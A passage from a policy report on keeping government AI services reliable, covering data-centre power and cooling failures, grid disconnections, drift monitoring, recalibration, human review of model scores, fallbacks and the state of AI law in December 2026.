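The 485 terawatt-hours are equivalent to a constant 55,000 MW. An agency whose assistant draws 4.2 MW would use about 1/13,000 of that. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW of computing equipment in November. The next two are Colossus 2, at 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

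An agency that uses 0.4% of such a site depends on the same power lines and cooling as the other 99.6%. Suppose a supplier has three sites that can each handle 100 units of work, and its customers need 240. If one site fails, the other two can handle only 200, so the supplier has to turn away a sixth of the work. Unless the agency's contract gives it priority, its requests are as likely to be turned away as anyone else's. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so this exposure may be growing.

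### When the cooling fails

Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. On July 19, 2022, the temperature in London reached a record 40°C, and both data centres of Guy's and St Thomas', a large hospital trust, failed. The two centres, each the other's backup, supported 371 IT systems, which held patient records, prescriptions and test orders. The failure had nothing to do with AI, but AI servers need cooling in the same way.

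According to the trust's official review, Guy's and St Thomas' (2023), the data centre at Guy's sent its first temperature alert at 11:29, and its air conditioning failed at 12:50. Staff started to shut down some of the equipment at 13:34, more than two hours after the first alert. By 14:16 the room had reached 50.3°C, compared with its normal temperature of about 20°C.

At St Thomas', the disks failed even though the room reached only 36.2°C, below the equipment's limit of 40°C. The review could not separate the effects of heat, dry air and old equipment. The software that monitored the room ran on the storage system that was failing, so staff lost contact with it at 13:28. The email alerts stopped less than an hour later.

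Both rooms were back to normal temperatures by 17:20, but disks kept failing until 22:00 and the main systems took weeks to recover. Staff worked on paper. In the first two weeks, the trust carried out 71% of its usual planned surgical admissions and 68% of its usual diagnostic tests. It spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology. By January 2023, the review had found one case of moderate harm to a patient and none of serious harm.

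Forecasters had predicted the heat days earlier, and the trust knew about several of the weaknesses. In 2018 a contractor had advised it to move the outdoor cooling units at St Thomas' to improve the airflow, but it had not done so. It had also put off replacing old equipment because a new records system was due in 2023. Its main protection was the second data centre, which would have helped with most faults, but heat was a common cause of failure at both sites.

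AI equipment leaves less time to react when cooling fails. According to the IEA, the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. The room at Guy's reached 45°C about 80 minutes after the air conditioning failed. If the equipment had produced ten times as much heat and nothing else had changed, it would have taken roughly eight minutes. New AI data centres have different cooling systems, so the actual time will vary, but it will probably be too short for staff to find and use a hose.

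### Water

Staff at Guy's and St Thomas' tried to cool the outdoor units by spraying them with water from a hose. A broken connector delayed them at St Thomas', and staff at Guy's had trouble finding a water supply.

Large data centres often evaporate water for routine cooling because this uses less electricity. Elsworth and colleagues put Google's water consumption at 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, or 0.26 millilitres for the median prompt. Ten million such prompts a day would use 2,600 litres, or roughly 100,000 litres at the assumed 10 Wh per prompt.

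The local water supply determines whether a data centre's water use limits its operation. In a drought, a water company might restrict a data centre's supply in the same weeks that hot weather makes cooling hardest. Google plans to use air cooling in normal operation at new sites where water is scarce. Air cooling largely removes the dependence on water but usually uses more electricity, and the grid may have little spare capacity on the hottest days.

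### Data centres that suddenly leave the grid

A data centre can disturb the grid by protecting its own equipment. When something short-circuits a power line, automatic switches disconnect the line within a fraction of a second and then try to reconnect it. Each failed attempt makes the voltage dip nearby. Data centres have backup batteries and generators, and some have a device that counts the dips. Power Magazine explains that after three dips in a minute, the device typically keeps the site on backup power until someone reconnects it to the grid by hand.

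In July 2024, data centres in Virginia drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, compared the effect to a large nuclear plant starting up without warning. A disconnection of similar size followed in February 2025.

The largest load transfer so far happened at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026. Wharton (2026) describes it in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, written for PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. A wire in northern Virginia had pulled free of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. The switches isolated the line correctly, but data centres using 2,970 MW moved to backup power. This drop in demand raised the voltage, which took another 1,099 MW of demand off the grid. In about a minute,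 total demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW.

PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. Its operators reduced output from power stations and brought the imbalance within limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour. Emanuel Bernabeu, chair of its operating committee, said the data centres were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early.

The services inside these data centres probably kept running, since that is the purpose of backup power. But each site depended on its generators until it reconnected to the grid, and would have lost power if they had failed. A larger disconnection could also make power stations shut down to prevent damage, causing a blackout. An agency might then have no electricity in its offices, even if its model was still running on backup power.

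Regulators are still writing the rules for data centres. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (May 2026) reported that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres and listed seven things they should do, such as recording how each site behaves during a fault. Grid companies face no penalty for ignoring the list. On July 16, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. These first standards will not specify which voltage dips a data centre must tolerate. NERC expects to settle that in 2027.

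Texas has already adopted such requirements. According to Henry's *Large Load Risk*, they also cover how data centres return to the grid, because thousands of megawatts of demand returning too quickly would cause a second disturbance.

### Cuts in an emergency and delays in connecting

Grid operators may also take data centres off the grid deliberately. American operators declare emergencies in three levels, and at the third they may have to cut off ordinary customers. In January 2026 the US Department of Energy (DOE) allowed the Texas grid operator to make data centres and other large customers run on their own generators as a last resort before or during the third level (DOE, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). Two days later DOE issued a similar order for PJM, another grid operator. PJM received further permissions for heatwaves in May (DOE, *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order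 to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic*, 2026) and at the end of June (The Energy Mag, *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave*, 2026). PJM's summary for July lists five alerts at the first and mildest level (PJM, 2026).

A 2025 Texas law requires large "non-critical" customers, including data centres, to accept power cuts when the grid operator is cutting off others, Utility Dive reported. In a later case about an AI data centre beside a wind farm, the developer and its customer argued that forcing the whole site offline was disproportionate. The state's regulator largely rejected this argument and barred the site from being paid for emergency power cuts, Utility Dive reports.

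These rules put power for homes and hospitals ahead of keeping a data centre on, which seems right. But they classify the electricity customer without considering which services depend on it. A benefits agency's AI assistant may run in the same data centre as a video generator, and the agency may not know which data centre that is. A four-hour power cut that the backup generators failed to cover would use up nearly half of the 8.8 hours of downtime that 99.9% availability allows in a year. It would also probably come during extreme heat or cold, when more people than usual need help.

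Slow grid connections leave suppliers with less spare capacity than they planned, but don't stop services that are already running. An agency may have to wait for reserved capacity or pay more for it, and a supplier is less able to absorb the loss of a site. The IEA reports that slow connections are pushing American developers to build gas-fired power stations on site, and that memory for AI chips is likely to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027.

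### Efficiency, smaller models and flexible demand

There are good reasons to expect these pressures to ease. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy used to process Google's median text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, mostly because of changes to the models. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Replacing every conventional web search in the world with a simple AI query would take less than 1% of the electricity data centres use now.

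An agency can also choose a smaller model, but it should count the energy used by failed attempts. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes a measure that divides the energy of all attempts by the number that succeed. Suppose a small model uses 1 Wh per attempt, and a large one uses 4 Wh and succeeds 90% of the time. The large model then uses 4.4 Wh per success. The small model uses 2 Wh per success if it succeeds half the time, but 5 Wh if it succeeds only one time in five. Large models also waste energy on failed tasks. When *AgentStop* (2026) ran agents on consumer devices, the larger of two models used 3.5 to 7 times as much energy on each task it failed.

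On-site power stations reduce dependence on the grid, but they break down and need maintenance. The IEA calculates that a data centre running on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. Turbines are in short supply, and only about a fifth of the American projects the IEA tracks by satellite had started clearing land or building. Batteries may help sooner, partly because AI data centres already need them to smooth out swings in power use of more than half their capacity within a second.

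Flexible demand, in which a data centre agrees to use less power when electricity is short, is probably the most promising of these options for the grid. Some grid operators could offer an earlier connection in return. Pausing the training of a new model for an evening does little harm, but interrupting a public service could prevent someone from claiming a benefit before a deadline. An agency should therefore find out whether its supplier has accepted such terms, and whether the supplier would pause training before interrupting the service.

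Greater efficiency has not reduced total electricity use so far. Data centres' consumption rose by 17% in 2025, and that of AI-focused ones by 50%. If each task took a tenth of the energy it took the year before, the 50% rise means that AI data centres did very roughly 15 times as much work, measured in identical tasks. The main model providers reported only three times as many active users, so most of the growth seems to have come from heavier use, such as reasoning, video and agents, and from training new models. Without the efficiency gains, electricity demand might have grown faster, or high costs might have kept many of these uses from spreading.

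No public AI service stopped for lack of electricity in the incidents described here. The London hospitals lost their cooling, and the Virginia data centres had backup power. Such a stoppage might not be recorded as a power failure, because an agency that rents a model sees only that the supplier's service has stopped responding.

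## Detecting failure and keeping the service running

An outage is obvious, but an agency will notice that its predictions have become worse only if it is measuring something. It can measure the input data first, because that data is available before anyone makes a decision.

### Monitoring the inputs

The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to check credit scores. An analyst divides a feature into bands and compares each band's share of new cases with its share of the training data:

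PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share), summed over the bands

In the earlier example, the share of jobseekers over 50 rose from 10% to 30%, so

PSI = (0.30 − 0.10) × ln(0.30/0.10) + (0.70 − 0.90) × ln(0.70/0.90) = 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27

The PSI is zero when old and new clients fall into the bands in identical shares. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a common rule of thumb that treats any value above 0.2 as an alarm, but uses 0.25 for loans. Both limits are too low for a small office, because with ten bands and 50 new clients, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18.

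A PSI of 0.27 means that the mix of clients has changed, but the decisions may be as good as before. If each client over 50 still has a 40% risk of long-term unemployment, the model's predictions for these clients are no worse than they were. If a factory closure instead raises that risk to 70% while the mix of ages stays the same, the PSI is zero, but the predictions for everyone over 50 are badly wrong.

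Solozobov demonstrated both problems on 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. A simple model trained on loans from 2008 stayed in place until 2018, while four monitors compared each year's applicants and scores with those of 2008. The PSI for the applicants' features was above 0.5 every year, and from 2012 onwards all four monitors raised an alarm every year. Staff would soon learn to ignore such constant alarms. Solozobov then changed the recorded outcomes of up to a quarter of the loans in a year, without changing the applicants' details. The monitors' readings stayed the same, as they had to, because the monitors don't use outcomes. The same would be true of any monitor that uses only inputs and scores, however sophisticated.

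Input monitoring is much better at finding broken data. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault in a child-welfare model's database queries wrongly set some of its inputs to zero. If the share of families with no earlier reports suddenly jumped from 30% to 90%, the PSI would be 1.8, and an economic change would be unlikely to explain it. But some faults leave the totals looking normal. When HMRC's matching period grew from one year to five, the share of claimants with a match hardly changed, so an agency also needs to check the settings.

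An agency can detect a change in the law without statistics, but someone has to keep a list of coming reforms and the models each one affects.

### An alarm for harmful shifts

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, November 2026) proposes an alarm for tabular foundation models that is meant to go off only when a shift in the data reduces accuracy. The method, CALD, needs old cases with known outcomes and a batch of new cases whose outcomes are not yet known. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to keep predicting the old cases correctly while contradicting its first predictions about the new ones.

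If the new cases resemble the old ones, these aims conflict, because the model can't reverse its prediction for one jobseeker without also changing it for a very similar one in the old files. Its error on the old cases therefore stays high. If the new cases are unlike the old ones, the model can reverse its predictions for them with little effect on the old cases, and its error on the old cases falls. CALD raises an alarm when that error is lower than in 95% of trial runs on ordinary data, so an agency that ran the test every week would get two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed.

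The researchers tested CALD on 14 datasets with two models, TabPFN and TabICL. In seven, the shift reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which they counted as harmful. With whichever model did better on each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of the harmful batches in six of these seven datasets and 71% in the other. An agency would not know beforehand which model to choose, and detection rates can differ widely between them. On one set of medical images, CALD detected every batch with TabICL but only 19% with TabPFN.

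CALD was less reliable at avoiding false alarms. With either model, it raised them on at least 98% of batches from a bank's marketing data and at least 92% of batches from hospital readmission records, although accuracy had barely changed. It still compared well with 15 existing methods, several of which caught most harmful shifts only because they raised an alarm almost every time.

We can learn little about benefit claims from these results. Five of the seven harmful shifts involved images or text that the researchers had converted into numbers, and the other two involved heart disease and forest cover. In the datasets closest to government records, such as the census income data, the shifts were harmless, so they did not test whether CALD can detect harmful ones. The method also excludes pure label shift and concept shift, which is a change in the link between features and outcomes. Such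 changes caused most of the large losses of accuracy in the census comparisons described earlier, so an agency that relied on CALD alone would have no protection against the most common serious problem.

### Checking the results

An agency can confirm a concept shift only from outcomes, which arrive late. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for loans. An employment service that predicts year-long unemployment can get an earlier indication by checking how many people in each risk group have found work after three months. An agency that decides claims can watch the share of appeals that succeed. Both measures are imperfect, because people who find work early may differ from the rest and many people with a good case never appeal.

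Experts can check a chatbot's answers the same week it gives them. If they grade 200 randomly chosen answers and find 90% accurate, the accuracy of all its answers is probably within about four percentage points of that. They can also rerun a fixed set of questions whenever the supplier changes the model.

If a system selects cases for investigation, the agency also has to audit a random sample of the cases the system doesn't flag, as the earlier example of employees' claims showed. In the invented example below, an agency receives 11,000 claims a year, investigates the 1,000 its model flags, and audits 300 of the remaining 10,000 at random. Between the two years, a new rule creates a type of error that the model wasn't trained to recognise.

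| | Before the new rule | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims among the 1,000 flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong claims in the audit of 300 | 6 | 18 |
| Estimated wrong claims among the 10,000 not flagged | 200 | 600 |
| Share of all wrong claims that the model catches | 67% | 40% |

Without the audit, the agency would know only that precision was still 40% and would conclude that nothing had changed. The estimates are rough, since six errors in 300 are consistent with about 100 to 400 wrong claims among those not flagged. But a rise from 6 to 18 is unlikely to be chance and justifies a larger audit.

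Each housing benefit review cost the British government about £22, so 300 audits would cost about £6,600 at that rate. The agency should tell the 300 people that it chose them at random and keep paying them during the check.

Failing to check unflagged cases can be dangerous when safety is at stake. In an opinion piece in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, Natasha Tusikov and Blayne Haggart attribute three deaths from listeria in 2024 to the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's reliance on an algorithm, and on bad data, to decide which food plants to investigate. The piece doesn't examine how the algorithm worked. Still, a few random visits each month would give inspectors some chance of finding a contaminated plant that the algorithm had ranked as safe.

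A model can also pass all these checks without doing any good. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues argue that an agency should judge a system by whether it helps staff make decisions that achieve the policy's aim, rather than by the model's performance in isolation. To find this out, the service would have to compare jobseekers whose support depended on the score with a random group whose support did not.

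### When to recalibrate and when to retrain

When an agency finds that its predictions have worsened, it can recalibrate or retrain the model. Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing the model, for example by turning every 50% into 44%. It needs few new outcomes, but it can't correct the order in which the model ranks people. Retraining can correct the ranking, but it needs many more outcomes and a new round of testing.

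Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared these choices using 1,347,681 American consumer loans, again from Lending Club. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 to predict default, then tested four policies for maintaining it on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. One policy never changed the model. Another recalibrated it every year on the previous year's loans, and a third retrained it every year on the previous three years' loans. The fourth changed the model only when changes in both the applicants and the measured performance exceeded set limits, or when the applicants had changed very severely. It retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice.

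| Policy | ROC-AUC | Calibration error (points) | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0.608 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 2.6 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 2.5 | 45 |
| Changes when triggered | 0.641 | 3.2 | 12 |

Recalibration reduced the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed default rates, almost as much as retraining did, at a fifth of the assumed cost. As expected, it did not improve the ranking. It therefore suits a system with a fixed threshold, such as the Dutch Work Profiler with its 50% threshold, but doesn't help a service that offers places to the highest-ranked people. Performance also varied more from year to year with yearly recalibration than with no changes, probably because each adjustment followed the quirks of a single year.

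The triggered policy achieved over half of yearly retraining's improvement in ranking, at about a quarter of the cost. Rahman and Tabassum assumed that retraining costs 5 units and recalibration 1. The policy's total of 12 seems to include the first training, since one retraining and two recalibrations would come to 7. The two researchers also chose the policy's limits after comparing many settings over the same nine years. An agency has to set its limits in advance, so it should expect a less favourable result.

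Retraining would probably help a government less than the study suggests. In Solozobov's version of the data, Lending Club grew from 4,716 loans in 2009 to 376,905 in 2015, so the retrained models had far more examples as well as newer ones. A national benefits agency that already has a million records would gain less. The comparison also assumes that a lender knows by January how the previous year's loans turned out, although many of them have two years left to run. The definition of default stayed the same over the nine years, whereas a parliament can change the definitions a government system relies on. The researchers also did not check whether any group of borrowers did worse under one policy than another.

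For most agencies, a sensible routine would be to check calibration once a year, adjust it if the gap is large, and retrain when the ranking gets worse or the law changes. Before switching, staff should run the old and new versions side by side on the latest cases with known outcomes, including cases from small groups, and keep the old version in case the new one performs poorly. Buying a model designed to tolerate change cannot yet replace this routine. Nguyen and colleagues tried a version of TabPFN built for that purpose, and every shift that had been harmful was still harmful.

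### Passing cases to a person

Even a recently trained model will receive cases it should not decide. The simplest way to identify them is to use the model's own probability estimates. For example, a system might approve claims when the estimated risk of error is below 5% and send the rest to staff. This works for cases that are difficult in a familiar way, but it fails for unfamiliar ones if the model is confident and wrong, as with the 255 forecasts that all predicted Hurricane Lee would stay moderate.

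An agency therefore also needs limits that don't depend on the model's confidence. It can exclude any claim with an income above the highest in the training data, any claim under a rule less than a year old, and any household type with fewer than, say, 200 past examples. *Recital 75*, part of the EU AI Act's introductory text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, similarly suggests mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation outside "certain predetermined boundaries".

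When a system abstains, staff have to handle the case, and this adds the most work when they are busiest. If a system refers 15% of 1,000 weekly claims to staff and each takes half an hour, that is 75 hours of work a week, or two full-time staff. If a recession brings in unfamiliar claimants and the share rises to 40%, the work grows to 200 hours, and the office needs more than five. Without the extra staff, claims wait in a queue, and a manager will be tempted to loosen the limits so that the system abstains less often.

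### What happened in Allegheny County

The fault in Allegheny County offers a rare measurement of whether staff notice when a model is wrong. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the worker has also had a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records, that reflects how likely the child is to be removed from home or reported again. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

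The zeros in the data made some of these scores too high or too low, usually by a little. After the county discovered the fault, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one the worker had received. Workers' decisions had moved closer to the tool's scores since its introduction, so they had not been ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

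The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), repeated the analysis with stronger statistical methods in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They report that workers overrode the tool in most cases where its recommendation was wrong. In particular, workers still sent investigators when a score was too low. However, they were slightly inclined to follow wrong scores when they needed approval to depart from them. Differences in treatment by race and income were also smaller than if the county had followed the algorithm alone.

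In these studies, a "wrong" score is one that differs from the score the tool should have produced. Nobody could observe whether a score was wrong about the child. The workers could compare the score with what they had heard on the call and what they could look up in the family's records. For example, a score of 4 for a family with three earlier investigations would look odd to anyone who had read its file.

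Workers' experience also seems to affect their decisions. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that senior workers in Allegheny sent investigators to families more often than junior and temporary workers did, even when the families had the same characteristics and scores. A county that replaced its senior staff with junior or temporary workers would therefore make different decisions even if the model stayed the same, though the finding doesn't show which group was right.

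### Why reviewers elsewhere miss errors

Other research is less encouraging. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels they believed an AI system had suggested. Participants corrected fewer wrong labels when corrections took extra effort, and those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

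Much of the difference between these findings and Allegheny's may come from who took part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a defendant would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had experts do tasks from their own jobs, and three others that did the same found only weak evidence of bias. So trained officials probably do better than the laboratory results suggest, as long as their working conditions don't push them towards the habits of online workers.

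Staff can also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often ignored correct advice. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. If reviewers correct 60 of those errors but also overturn 5% of the 900 correct decisions, they add 45 new errors, and the agency pays for 1,000 reviews to reduce its errors from 100 to 85. Overrides may also be unfair. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of American courts in which judges set aside low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black.

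Time is the easiest condition to check. A caseworker who handles 40 cases in a 7.5-hour day has about 11 minutes for each. That is not enough to read a 50-page asylum interview, even if the procedure requires staff to check the summary. Tusikov and Haggart warn that agencies introducing AI to cut costs will give staff even less time, and that people who rarely make decisions themselves may lose the skill to notice a bad one.

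Reviewers also need information that did not come from the model. Canada's immigration department acknowledged using generative AI in refusing an application for permanent residence. The tool had attributed the wrong job duties to the applicant. The department says its tools don't refuse applications or recommend refusal, and it rates summarising as low-risk. But an official who follows every rule can still wrongly refuse an application by relying on a false summary.

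Finally, reviewers need the authority to disagree with a score, which requiring an extra signature can weaken. Allegheny's approval rule is defensible because failing to investigate may leave a child in danger, but such a rule also makes wrong scores harder to correct. An agency can test its reviewers by adding a few cases with known mistakes to their normal work and counting how many they catch. Eiermann et al. (2026) observe in *Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* that it has been difficult to study how staff combine their own expertise with a score, so an agency shouldn't assume that results from another county apply to its own staff.

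### Starting small

A staged rollout limits how many people an undetected fault can affect. It works only if the agency waits for the results of one stage before starting the next. HMRC did not wait in its first rollout, and only the relaunch had a firm cap.

The first stage can be small. With about 100 randomly chosen cases whose results are known, an agency can measure a success rate to within roughly ten percentage points. That would have been enough to distinguish HMRC's 54% in the pilot from its 38% in the rollout. If families have a month to reply and staff need two weeks to decide, the stage takes about six weeks. The agency should write down beforehand which result would make it stop and who can order that, because a minister may have announced the savings by the time the results arrive.

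### What a fallback has to include

If the agency switches its system off or loses it in an outage, people still need decisions. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a day. With an AI tool that summarises the evidence, each claim takes 20 minutes and staff can decide 1,100 a day. Without it, each claim takes 40 minutes and they can decide only 550. After a five-day outage, 2,250 claims are waiting. Once the tool is restored, the office can clear only 100 of them a day while keeping up with new claims, so it needs more than four weeks to catch up.

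If the office had used the tool to halve its staff, the cuts would be an obvious cause of the delay. Tusikov and Haggart note that the Canadian government plans to use AI at scale while cutting 28,000 jobs by 2029. Besides having enough staff, an office needs people who know the cases. When Quebec reorganised social assistance around algorithms in 2025, it abolished the role of the agents who had followed each client's file from start to finish and divided their work among officials in different regions. According to Tusikov and Haggart, staff then wrongly told one man that he was ineligible, and he killed himself. They argue that the mistake was worse because no agent knew his file.

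Staff can keep their skills by deciding a random 5% of claims without the tool. In this office, that means 50 claims a day at an extra 20 minutes each, or about 17 hours, less than 5% of the staff's time. The agency can also continuously compare decisions made with and without the tool, which would reveal a gradual decline in quality.

Claimants need a way to reach the service that doesn't depend on the failed system. During the November 2026 attack on Britain's benefits department, the alternatives were telephones and jobcentres. A phone line helps only if staff can record a claim, on paper if necessary, with the date the person first tried to apply. They also need rules for paying people before all the checks are complete, and for recovering any overpayment later without causing hardship.

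Agencies need a copy of their records in another building, along with a computer there that can open them. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying the 858 terabytes that South Korea lost at Daejeon would take about eight days. That is feasible for a first copy, and later copies need to include only the changes. But restoring everything over the same connection would take another eight days, so a copy alone won't keep a service running. An agency should decide which records it would need within an hour of a failure, such as payment details, and keep those ready to use.

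Some systems have simple substitutes. An employment service can spend a month inviting people to interviews in the order they registered. A search box and a telephone number can replace a chatbot. Agents are harder to replace, because one that stops at step 12 of 20 may have changed an address without issuing the certificate. Staff can finish or undo the task only if the agent has recorded every completed step outside its own system.

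Switching the system off is the only convincing test of whether the service can run without it. An agency can start with one office on a quiet afternoon and work up to a full day near a deadline, counting how many claims staff decide and how long callers wait. It should restore some records from the backup, not just check that the backup exists. It should also practise for the first fallback failing, as the second data centre did at Guy's and St Thomas'.

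### What the law requires in December 2026

Most of the EU's binding rules on this subject have not yet taken effect. The AI Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems, including some that control access to essential public services, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that came into force on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows.

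A system on the market before that date is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if no one modifies them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A welfare agency could therefore lawfully run an old model for almost four more years without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply.

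When the duties apply, they will cover much of what this section describes. Developers must make a high-risk system perform consistently throughout its life, state its accuracy in the instructions, and deal with feedback loops if it keeps learning in use. But the European Commission's *Article 15* doesn't require every system to have a backup plan. It says only that robustness "may be achieved" through redundancy, which may include such plans.

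The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the agency's own duties when it uses the system. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it may present a risk as defined in the Act, and report serious incidents. It must also keep the system's logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. Six months is too short for a model that predicts year-long unemployment, because the agency would delete the predictions before it could check them.

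It is still unclear how much monitoring is enough. The European Commission has yet to publish guidance on monitoring plans, according to FPF. The updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, was ready by October 2026.

In April 2025, the White House budget office gave US federal agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI, under memorandum M-25-21. These include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

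Britain relies on disclosure. Government policy, not a statute, requires departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools. A record can describe how staff supervise a tool, but publishing one doesn't oblige the department to rehearse for an outage or audit cases the tool didn't flag.

There is little evidence on whether agencies comply. The EU's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so nobody can audit compliance with them. The American inventory in which Brookings found many gaps predates the April 2026 deadline, and a blank entry may reflect poor paperwork rather than a missing safeguard. Most countries in the OECD's survey did not audit government AI after deployment. Audits of individual systems have found faults, such as New York's overstated accuracy figures for its chatbot, but auditors tend to choose systems that are already in trouble, so their findings don't show how well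 the rest are run.
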